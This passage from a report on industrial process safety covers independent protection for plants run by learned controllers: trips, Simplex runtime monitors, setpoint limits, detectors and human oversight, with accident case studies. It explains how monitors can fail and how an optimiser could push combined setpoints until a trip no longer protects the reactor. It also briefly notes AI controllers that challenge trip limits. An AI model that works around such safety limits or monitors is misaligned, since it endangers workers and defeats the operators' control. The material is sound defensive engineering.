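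### A trip on a reactor run by a learned controller

Suppose a company uses a learned controller to run a reaction that gives off heat. The controller has learned to adjust feed and cooling to get more product, in ways nobody can fully explain. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

The reactor normally runs at 80 °C. Above 120 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than even the emergency cooling can remove it. The worst the controller can do is open the feed valve fully and shut off the normal cooling, which raises the temperature by 3 °C a minute.

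A trip protects the reactor by shutting it down automatically, like the one on the pressure vessel. It has its own temperature sensor and a small logic unit that the learned controller cannot write to. It also has its own shut-off valve on the feed line, since the controller may have left the ordinary feed valve open. When the trip acts, it closes the shut-off valve and opens another valve to start the emergency cooling.

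The trip must act well before 120 °C, because the temperature keeps rising for a while after the feed stops and the emergency cooling starts. If the heating rate then falls by 0.5 °C a minute every minute, it takes six minutes to drop from 3 °C a minute to zero. The average rate over those six minutes is 1.5 °C a minute, so the temperature rises by another 9 °C.

| Allowance | Temperature rise |
|---|---|
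| The sensor runs one minute behind the reactor | 3 °C |
| The sensor may read slightly low | 1.5 °C |
| The valves take 30 seconds to move | 1.5 °C |
| The reactor keeps heating until the cooling takes hold | 9 °C |
| Total | 15 °C |

The highest safe setting for the trip is therefore 120 − 15 = 105 °C. Real reactions speed up as they get hotter, so an engineer would use measured heating curves instead of a constant rate. But the only fact the calculation would need about the learned controller is still the most harm its valves can do.

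A person could in principle do the same job. After the controller goes wrong, the reactor takes just under ten minutes to reach 109.5 °C, the last temperature at which starting the shutdown still keeps it below 120 °C. In that time, the operator would have to notice the fault, decide that it is real and press the button.

The trip works whatever causes the overheating, but the accident rate still depends on how often the trip has to act. If the controller overheats the reactor twice a year and the trip fails once in 100 demands, an overheating will go unstopped once in 50 years, compared with once in 1,000 years for the pressure vessel and its shutdown. At two demands a year, the trip is also no longer in low-demand mode. Markussen and colleagues advise training the AI not to challenge the trip limits, to avoid needless shutdowns. This would also reduce the accident rate, because the trip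 would have to act less often.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor offers a less drastic response than shutting the reactor down. It is a separate and usually simpler program that monitors a function in operation and overrides it when a limit is near. It can pass control to a basic controller that holds the reactor at 80 °C without optimizing yield.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process-control systems. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the plant. A baseline controller, simple enough to verify, can take over, and a verified decision module chooses between them. The two controllers need not be equally capable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation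 Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, calls this asymmetry fundamental.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the baseline controller, taking over from there, can keep the system within limits from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, illustrates the gap with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no braking can save it. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate a, and the wall is a distance d away, the state is recoverable only while the speed v satisfies

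v² ≤ 2 × a × d

The same formula applies to the reactor, with temperature in place of position and heating rate in place of speed. If the baseline controller reduces the heating rate by 0.5 °C per minute each minute, as the emergency cooling did, a reactor at temperature T and heating at r degrees per minute will peak at T + r². Suppose the designer caps this peak at 100 °C, 5 °C below the trip, to give the baseline controller a chance to act first. The recoverable states are then those with T + r² no higher than 100.

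The monitor must switch before the reactor reaches the edge of this region, because it checks only at intervals and the advanced controller could take the worst possible action between checks. Mehmood and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one interval and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region. Suppose the monitor checks every 30 seconds, and the heating rate can rise by at most 0.5 °C per minute between checks, up to its maximum of 3 °C per minute. If we ignore sensor delay, the boundaries are as follows.

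| Heating rate now | Highest recoverable temperature | Temperature at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C a minute | 100 °C | 99.6 °C |
| 1 °C a minute | 99 °C | 97.1 °C |
| 2 °C a minute | 96 °C | 92.6 °C |
| 3 °C a minute | 91 °C | 89.5 °C |

A monitor that used only temperature would always have to switch at 89.5 °C, in case the reactor was heating at full speed. A monitor that also uses the rate of heating can leave the learned controller running up to 99.6 °C when the temperature is steady. A slower monitor would need wider margins and would interfere more.

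Handing control back requires a stricter condition than taking it away, because control might otherwise switch back and forth every few seconds. Mehmood and colleagues' design returns control only when the system is so far inside the recoverable region that another switch cannot be needed for several intervals. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes versions that wait for a person to assess the problem and reset the system.

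Most real processes have no simple formula for the recoverable region. Designers can compute an approximation in advance, but it tends to be much smaller than the true region and so causes unnecessary switching. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the baseline controller's recovery at every step, which takes more computing power and becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between caution and computation. The baseline controller also needs actuators strong enough to bring the system back. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor overrides a learned controller before recovery would require more force than the backup's actuators can supply.

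Simplex is useful for software that its owner keeps retraining. *S3A* (2012) notes that engineers can safely upgrade the complex controller while the simple parts stay in place. Without such a layer, every new version of the reactor's controller would need its own safety argument.

Simplex still requires trust in software, but the programs that must be trusted are smaller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, an operating system crash can stop the monitor along with the complex controller. *S3A* describes a version that puts the decision module and baseline controller on a separate processing unit. Sensors matter just as much. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a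 survey of learned models that predict how their surroundings will behave, recommends that designers report which sensors the monitor depends on and the longest delay before it acts. Because the monitor can fail in these ways, the reactor keeps its trip at 105 °C as a backup.

### Limits on what an optimiser may ask for

A company can also give the AI less authority to begin with. In a common arrangement, an optimiser chooses only a target value, the setpoint, and an ordinary control loop moves the valves to try to hold it. The trade-press article *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race* (Foster, 2026) recommends allowable ranges, rate limits and safe states that the model cannot override.

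In the reactor, a small program between the optimiser and the control loop might accept only setpoints from 76 to 86 °C and move them by no more than 1 °C every ten minutes. If the optimiser sends a setpoint of 150 °C, the loop receives 81 °C ten minutes later and 86 °C after an hour. The rate limit gives people time to notice the error, and the range limits how far the setpoint can move if they don't.

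The rate limit does not stop the slow drift that Koelemij describes, because each step is small enough to pass. The range stops the drift for one setpoint, but most optimisers adjust several. Suppose this one also controls the strength of the feed and pushes it to the top of its range, where the reactor can heat at 4 °C a minute instead of 3. By the same calculation as before, the temperature would then rise by 23.5 °C after reaching the trip limit. With the trip set at 105 °C, it would peak at 128.5 °C, so the trip would no longer protect the reactor even though the optimiser had not changed it.

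Setpoint limits therefore have to preserve the assumptions behind the trip as well as keep each value reasonable. Engineers can do this by limiting combinations of values, or by fitting a feed pipe too narrow to let the reactor heat faster than 3 °C a minute, whatever setpoints the optimiser sends. Koelemij notes that process safety engineers prefer to remove or reduce a hazard in this way before adding protection against it, and that AI safety has very few equivalent measures.

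### Automating barriers that people now start

Many existing barriers require a person to press a button. Markussen and colleagues suggest that a company that introduces AI into a control or advisory function may need to make such a barrier fully automatic. They also recommend that the industry explore automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI, because they expect AI to make it harder for operators to tell when to act.

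Replacing manual activation with automatic activation can be expensive. An operator deciding whether to shut down a process combines many clues, including several readings, the recent history, the sound of a pump and what the crew next door is doing. An automatic system needs a sensor for each clue it uses and logic to combine them. Markussen and colleagues expect it to require a more advanced safety system than manual activation does, with different types of sensors and more advanced logic.

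That logic makes an independent layer harder to verify, which weakens one of its main strengths. The reactor's trip is easy to verify because it compares one measurement with one limit. A system that weighs eight measurements to decide whether a crane lift looks wrong is much more like the kind of software it is supposed to guard against. The proposal is most convincing where one or two extra sensors can replace the operator's judgement, as the angle measurement on a drilling rig's riser does.

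### Whether AI may be part of the protection

Supporters of outside protection disagree about whether the protective layer may contain AI. Koelemij opposes using AI there and wants protection layers to be separate from anything that learns and deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same action.

The energy company Equinor leaves more room for AI. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, present a framework that fits AI into the company's existing bow-tie method. An AI application can be a technical barrier element, for example by shutting down equipment. It can also monitor the condition of other barriers or help operators with safety-critical tasks, such as interpreting a flood of alarms. Under the framework, technical barriers should still be independent of other systems "as far as practicable". Ringstad and colleagues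 acknowledge that the framework needs more work on practical tools. So far it is more useful for showing where AI fits among the barriers than for deciding whether to use it there.

In December 2025, nine national cyber-security and intelligence agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its stated reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can produce plausible but false information. The guidance does not exclude every kind of machine learning from safety work, since its list of established and potential uses includes small predictive models in local controllers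 that help maintain a known safe state.

Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners largely supports the case for outside protection. They advise plant owners to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, and to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They urge caution with AI that acts directly on the process, because problems can escalate before operators notice. However, they often recommend keeping a person in the loop to address this, and Ringstad and colleagues criticise current approaches to AI risk for relying too heavily on people as the last barrier.

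These positions can be reconciled by wiring an AI detector so that it can start a shutdown but never block or delay one. Markussen and colleagues can imagine AI being added in this way, in the longer term, to safety functions that only a person activates today. If the detector misses a danger, the simple trip still acts at its limit and the plant is no worse off than before. If it detects a danger that the trip cannot measure, it can start a shutdown that the trip would not have started. However, its false alarms stop production unnecessarily.

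### False shutdowns

Every automatic layer will sometimes act when nothing is wrong, and more sensors make this more frequent. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in 20 years, a system that trips on any one of six sensors will stop the plant needlessly about once every three years and four months.

Engineers reduce the problem by voting, which means measuring the same thing with three sensors and triggering a trip only when two agree. A single faulty sensor then cannot cause a trip. If the staff replace a faulty sensor within a week, two independent false readings will coincide about once in 3,500 years. But voting triples the number of sensors, and it does not help if one condition affects all three.

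Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls a military fighter out of a dive if it is about to hit the ground, shows how much false activations matter to users. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also turn the system off, which increased their trust in it.

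A Norwegian plant cannot copy that last feature because the guidance advises against overridable interlocks. To gain acceptance, its safety layer needs well-chosen limits and a controller that stays away from them. The plant can also be more cautious than a fighter pilot, since a needless shutdown usually costs money rather than causing a mission to fail.

### Processes with no safe stop

A trip is of little use where stopping is dangerous. Simplex can still help, because its baseline controller only has to reach a condition it can maintain, which need not be a stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the examples of an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A ship that has to stay in position could similarly fall back on a simple controller that only holds it there.

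Such a backup has to keep working for as long as the process needs it. Once it takes over, it is a continuous-mode function, and its designers have to build it to the matching standard. This is easier than building the whole advanced controller to that standard because the backup is small and its task is narrow, but the plant still needs high-integrity software even with independent protection.

Faults in the protection itself are also harder to handle. If the reactor's trip loses its sensor, it can shut the reactor down, as § 34 requires. Auto GCAS instead stops protecting the pilot if a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Where no condition is safe without active control, designers have to choose between a protective layer that may act on bad information and one that may be unavailable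 when the control function fails.

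## Can an unsafe state be detected without relying on the function itself?

An independent layer needs a signal that the control function cannot corrupt. A second sensor can supply one for an overheating reactor or an overfilled tank, though two accidents in 2005 show how companies can fail even in these cases. Where no single sensor reveals the danger, engineers have to rely on a second program or a statistical detector, and the evidence that these work is weaker.

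### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the control room display showed 2.4 metres and falling. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, evaporated and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

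The level transmitter measured the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid, over a span of 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid covered that body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell as the tower filled. Tests after the accident showed that, at the temperature in the base of the tower, a submerged transmitter would read 78%, the figure the operators saw. The calibration sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid.

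This error was hard to spot because the operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and it appeared to do so.

The night crew had already filled the tower past 2.4 metres, the level at which a separate, hard-wired switch should have sounded an alarm, but no alarm sounded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found the switch's internal parts worn, misaligned and binding. Staff had reported it faulty several times in two years, but leaking isolation valves kept technicians from completing the repair. Leaking valves had also delayed work on the transmitter and on the sight glass, a window for reading the level directly, which was too dirty to use. The three instruments worked in different ways but depended on the same neglected maintenance.

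Another alarm, triggered by the transmitter, did sound at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. Crews routinely filled the tower past the level that set it off during startups. No automatic system cut the feed at a high level, so a working switch would only have given the crew a second alarm.

The flow readings were another way to check the level. At one point they showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, although the second figure was wrong and probably nothing was leaving. Even if both figures had been right, the level would have risen by roughly nine metres an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level reading. But the screen that showed the operator how much product was leaving the unit did not show how much liquid was coming in.

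The drum that received the overflow had its own high-level alarm, which also failed. Investigators later found a hole in its float. Technicians had tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod. This checked the switch but not whether liquid would lift the float, so the alarm could have passed every test while being unable to detect liquid.

### Buncefield

The other accident happened on 11 December 2005 at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. Tank 912 was receiving petrol by pipeline overnight. At 3:05 a.m. its gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used that reading, so none sounded. *Buncefield*, the report on the causes by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), says petrol was spilling from the roof by 5:37 a.m. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded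 shortly after 6 a.m. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed no one.

An independent switch higher in the tank should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. It had a lever for testing, which had to be padlocked level afterwards because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installer's staff left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering.

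The gauge and the switch were technically separate, but the same contractor had supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and no one had established why. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that the unreliable gauge and the frequently disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other. Managers did not consider the two weaknesses together.

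As at Texas City, comparing flow with level could have revealed the fault. The pipeline filling the tank was carrying 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered between the gauge sticking and the overflow. But the supervisors had no independent reading of the flow in that pipeline. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauging system could compare the intended movement of liquid in a tank with the actual movement, and raise an alarm if they differed. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912.

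### What accident reports leave out

In both accidents, a simple instrument could have detected the unsafe state. In the detection-share formula given earlier, *d* was close to 1, but *p*, the chance that the layer fails when needed, was too high. The accidents therefore support the idea that a physical limit can be measured independently, but they also show that a separate device shown on a drawing may not work in practice.

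Accident reports cannot show how often independent switches work. Suppose these switches face 1,000 overfilling tanks and stop 990 of them. Investigators will write ten reports, each describing a failed switch. If the switches had stopped only 500, there would be more reports, but each would read much the same. Companies rarely publish successful trips, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from public records. A plant's own log of trips and tests is better evidence, provided that the tests closely resemble real demands.

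These accidents also provide little evidence about the grey area, because the dangerous condition in each was a high liquid level, which a single sensor can measure.

### A second program as the check

If no simple measurement shows the danger, a company can calculate the answer in two different ways. Markussen and colleagues suggest comparing an AI system's results with those of a different technology, such as a simulation without AI. Engineers have long done something similar with conventional software. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if two programs produced different results.

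In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a simple comparison or vote checks the outputs. Redundant hardware works well partly because components wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not automatically follow for software, whose faults come from its design. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

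The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, in which each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same common faults from every program.

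The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared them with a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But the programs that failed tended to fail on the same cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
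| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 cases in which more than one failed. The actual number was ten times higher, far more than chance could explain. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would coincide, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

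Redundancy still helped. A companion paper, *An Empirical Study of Failure Probabilities in Multi-Version Software* (1986), examined groups of three of these programs that decided by majority vote. On average, a group failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the same calculation would have given an improvement of more than 600 times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

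### Objections to the experiment

The result annoyed some supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed the experiment. They had tested only whether failures were statistically independent, and had concluded that the method should be used with care, not that it was useless.

The programmers were students, and most had only a few months of work experience. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes would not necessarily be independent. Those mistakes could be even more concentrated in the hard parts of the problem, since careful work removes the easy errors first. The programs were also highly reliable, so it is difficult to dismiss them as careless student work.

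A better objection is that two programs could fail on the same case but give different wrong answers. Each program produced 241 results per case, most of them intermediate, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. A majority vote might fail when the wrong answers differ, but a comparison would still reveal that something was wrong. It might therefore have detected some of the 1,255 shared failures. This matters for a plant that can stop safely when its programs disagree, as the Swedish trains could.

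The missile problem was also small, and one experiment cannot supply a correction factor for every kind of software. More experiments cannot easily settle the matter for the most critical functions either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that tests cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to observe. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it for granted.

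### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Cost used to limit this kind of redundancy, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. A company could also use one AI model to check another's decisions. In both cases, the benefit depends on how often the models are wrong on the same input.

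*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

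So buying the second model from another supplier does not by itself make the check independent, and choosing the best available model for each role may make it less so. However, these figures come from language models answering questions, so they are a poor guide to the exact rate at which two models reading pressures and flows would err together. That rate has to be measured on the task itself. A physical calculation, such as the balance of flows at Texas City, is a more promising check on a learned model because it does not come from the same training data. It can still fail at the same time as the model if both use the same faulty sensor.

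### Detectors that look for unusual patterns

A detector can also learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the plant departs from it. Researchers often test such detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel (1993) of the Eastman Chemical Company described in *A Plant-Wide Industrial Process Control Problem*. The simulation includes a reactor, a condenser and a separator, provides 41 measurements, and lets the user switch on a set of faults.

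*Fault Detection in Industrial Processes Using Canonical Variate Analysis and Dynamic Principal Component Analysis* (Russell, Chiang and Braatz, 2000) compares several statistical methods on a simulated plant. One of them, principal component analysis, learns how the measurements usually vary together and checks whether each new set fits the pattern. The plant supplied a new set every three minutes, and the researchers chose the alarm limits so that about 1% of normal sets would exceed them. The table gives approximate results for one version of this method.

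| Fault | Share of faulty readings flagged |
|---|---|
| Sudden change in feed composition | Over 99% |
| Slow drift in reaction speed | 95% |
| Sudden change in condenser cooling-water temperature | 25% |
| Sticking condenser cooling-water valve | 3% |
| Sudden change in the temperature of one feed | 1% |

The last figure is no better than the false alarm rate, so the detector effectively failed to detect that fault. The drift has a high score because the simulation ran for 40 hours after the fault began, and the detector took about two hours to detect it. Such a delay would make detection useless if harm followed in 20 minutes.

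The cooling-water fault shows how a control system can hide a problem. The detector picked up the initial disturbance, but the control loops compensated and returned most measurements to normal within about ten hours, while the fault persisted. A method that also modelled how readings change over time kept detecting it. The sticking-valve and feed-temperature faults were still very difficult to detect with any of the methods compared.

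Neural networks trained on labelled examples of each fault have since achieved much higher scores, often above 90% on the easier faults. Many papers leave out the sticking valve, the feed temperature change and a related random variation in feed temperature, because almost no method detects them reliably. The scores also measure only how well a network recognises the kinds of fault it was trained on, whereas a safety engineer needs the independent layer most for faults that nobody anticipated.

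Missing a fault does not always mean missing an unsafe state. If the controllers fully compensate for a change in feed temperature, there may be no danger to detect. The simulated plant also has ordinary shutdown limits on pressure, temperature and liquid levels. The benchmark therefore measures early warning better than protection, and its results cannot be used directly as *d* in the formula.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using such a detector as an automatic trip. With a reading every three minutes, a 1% false alarm rate means almost five false alarms a day. Limiting needless shutdowns to one in ten years requires a rate below one in 1.7 million readings. Requiring several alarms in a row lowers the rate but adds to the delay.

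### Small deviations and slow drift

The difficulty with small deviations is partly a matter of arithmetic. Every measurement fluctuates, and a detector has to separate a real change from this noise. Averaging *n* readings reduces random noise by the square root of *n*. If σ is the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) and δ the change to be detected, a detector that wrongly raises an alarm, or misses the change, only about once in 740 averages needs

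n = (6 × σ ÷ δ)²

Halving the size of a change quadruples the time needed to detect it. At one reading every three minutes, a change three times the size of the noise takes four readings, or 12 minutes, to detect. A change half the size of the noise takes 144 readings, or more than seven hours.

The calculation assumes that the noise is random and that normal conditions do not change. In a real plant, each reading resembles the last, the weather changes, equipment gets dirty and the feed varies from day to day. A slow fault can look like any of these. If engineers let the detector update its baseline to avoid false alarms, the baseline may gradually come to include the fault as well. Without updates, the detector will eventually raise alarms about harmless ageing.

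Simulations tend to make detectors look better than they are, because the researcher decides what is normal and knows when the fault begins. The standard Tennessee Eastman tests also start from steady operation, but the Texas City refinery explosion happened during a startup. An analysis by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal running. A detector trained on steady operation would probably raise alarms throughout a startup, giving the crew good reason to switch it off.

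These detectors normally read the same instruments as the control system, and they are independent of it only if they have their own measurements. They may still catch one faulty sensor because its readings no longer agree with the others.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents often result from interactions between components that all work as specified. In such cases, a search for component failures will find nothing, however good the detector is.

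One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the cooling stayed low and the reactor overheated. Its relief valve opened and discharged the contents into the atmosphere.

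The software met its specification, and a second program written to the same specification would have produced the same output. This seriously weakens any check that compares a function with what it is supposed to do. It affects checks on the process much less, because the reactor still became too hot and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, and a temperature trip would also have responded.

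That reply works only where the danger changes a quantity that someone can measure early enough to act. It does not help with a crane that lowers its load onto a person. Detection is also only part of protection. In Leveson's example, the relief valve saved the vessel but released its contents. At Texas City, the tower's relief valves opened and sent liquid to a drum too small to hold it. Somebody had to decide in advance what the valves should discharge and where, and Leveson's approach aims to find flaws in such decisions.

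Leveson's argument also explains more about Buncefield than a list of broken parts does. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) applies an accident-analysis method based on her work and traces how information about the gauge's 14 faults in three months did not get from the control room to the operations manager. A better sensor in the tank would not have fixed that communication failure, but it might still have stopped the flow of petrol, so the two approaches conflict less than they may seem to. Leveson's is better for finding dangerous conditions that no one has listed, and an independent trip is better for stopping those that a measurement can detect.

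### What to measure for a particular function

General evidence does not show whether a given control function can be checked independently, but an owner could learn much by experiment. Engineers can connect the real control software to a simulated process and create many kinds of failure, including wrong sensor values, frozen outputs, badly timed commands and correct responses to unsuitable instructions. They then record how many of the resulting unsafe states the independent layer detects.

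If the layer detects all of 59 randomly chosen unsafe states, the engineers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of the population from which those states were drawn. To have the same confidence that it detects at least 99%, they need 299 trials without a miss. That would support a risk reduction factor of up to 100, before allowing for the layer's own failures. These figures don't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include in the population. Having a separate team design the faults would help, although Knight and Leveson's results suggest that it may overlook some of the same things.

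Each trial should also record how long after the start of the unsafe state the alarm sounded, and how much time was left to act. The slowest cases matter more than the average. Repeating the trials with each shared sensor, power supply and network connection disabled or giving false values would show how much detection depends on components it shares with the function.

False alarms need a different test, in which the detector runs on the actual plant for months, without authority to shut anything down, through startups, maintenance and changes of feed. A six-month trial cannot show that a detector will go ten years without a false trip, but it will soon show whether the detector raises a false alarm every week.

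Finally, the owner needs records of how the installed equipment performs. Tests should start with the physical condition, such as a rising liquid level, and end with the valve closing. A log of every real demand, including those where the protection worked, would supply the figures that published accident reports lack.

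## People as the independent check: the case and the evidence

An instrument detects only what it is set up to measure. Where no instrument can start a shutdown or hand control to a backup, a person has to recognise the unsafe state and respond. Many companies plan on this for good reasons, but decades of research also show how it can fail.

### What a person can add

An operator who knows a plant well may notice that something is wrong even if they have never seen that particular fault before. People vary in how they work, and automation tends to replace that variability with a fixed procedure. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this variability is indispensable, and that few of the usual methods for helping people work with machines would succeed without it. An operator who varies how they work may also be the one who adapts when the procedure does not fit.

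Markussen and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI systems were not yet suited to handling new and complex situations alone, and expected human oversight to remain essential for the foreseeable future. This part of the case depends on what software can do, so it will go out of date sooner than the rest.

People can also draw on information that the software lacks. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, notes that sensors supply structured data for a fixed purpose, such as a temperature or a level, while people can take in many kinds of information. This comparison comes from brainstorming and a literature review, so it does not measure how much the difference matters. But it clearly matters where no suitable sensor has been fitted. A crane driver can still see someone walk under the load, and a field operator can still smell gas or hear a pump labouring.

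The case for relying on people is strongest where no automatic safe state exists. A person can slow the process, start another pump, evacuate the area and call someone who knows the equipment, in whatever order the situation requires. A designer who cannot specify a safe response in advance may still be able to give a competent crew the means to find one.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that IEC 61511 requires companies to include the operator in the design, analysis and validation of safety systems. The article also warns that a late or incorrect response can cause an incident. An operator can therefore appear in the same risk calculation as both a barrier and a cause.

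Supervising an AI system does not always require knowing how it works. Markussen and colleagues think that insight into the process will usually be far more valuable than insight into the algorithm. In managed pressure drilling, for example, a driller who sees more fluid coming out of the well than going in knows that the well is flowing, and can catch a miscalculated pressure without knowing how it was calculated. A data scientist who understands the calculation could miss the error because they may not look at the flow.

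### What has to go right

Suppose the drilling controller miscalculates the pressure and the screen shows the value the driller asked for. The driller can prevent an accident only if all of the following happen.

1. The plant gives a sign that does not pass through the faulty software, such as a reading from separate flow meters.
2. The driller notices the sign among everything else on the screens.
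3. The driller understands that the well is flowing and that the meter is not simply wrong.
4. The driller decides to act, although the pressure looks normal and a false alarm would stop the work.
5. The driller acts while there is still time, using controls that the automation cannot override.
6. The driller still has the skill to carry out the action correctly.

The fifth step carries an easily overlooked risk. Wen warns that a control system designed to correct human error may treat a person's correction as the error and continue with its program. His example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight control software worked against the pilots.

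If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole response succeeds 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time, which gives a risk reduction factor of just under 4. To reach the factor of 10 that analysts commonly allow for such a barrier, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time. The first step also limits the result, as it does for an automatic layer. If only 80% of the unsafe states produce an independent sign, even a perfect crew cannot achieve a factor above 5.

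### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes most of the later steps harder. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can, she wrote, and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails.

Operators need practice to take over from automation. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting quickly and smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching automation may perform like a beginner. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Operators usually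 take over because something has gone wrong, so the job then needs more skill than usual.

It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator with just under ten minutes to shut down the reactor in the earlier example would have to either use part of that time to catch up or act without understanding the situation.

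People are poorly suited to watching for rare faults. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which leaves open who will notice when an alarm has stopped working. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

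Bainbridge's most important point for functions that nothing else can check is that the operator who monitors the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it can weigh more information, faster and more accurately, than a person can. The operator cannot repeat that calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, that same judgement is a weak basis for rejecting the computer's answer.

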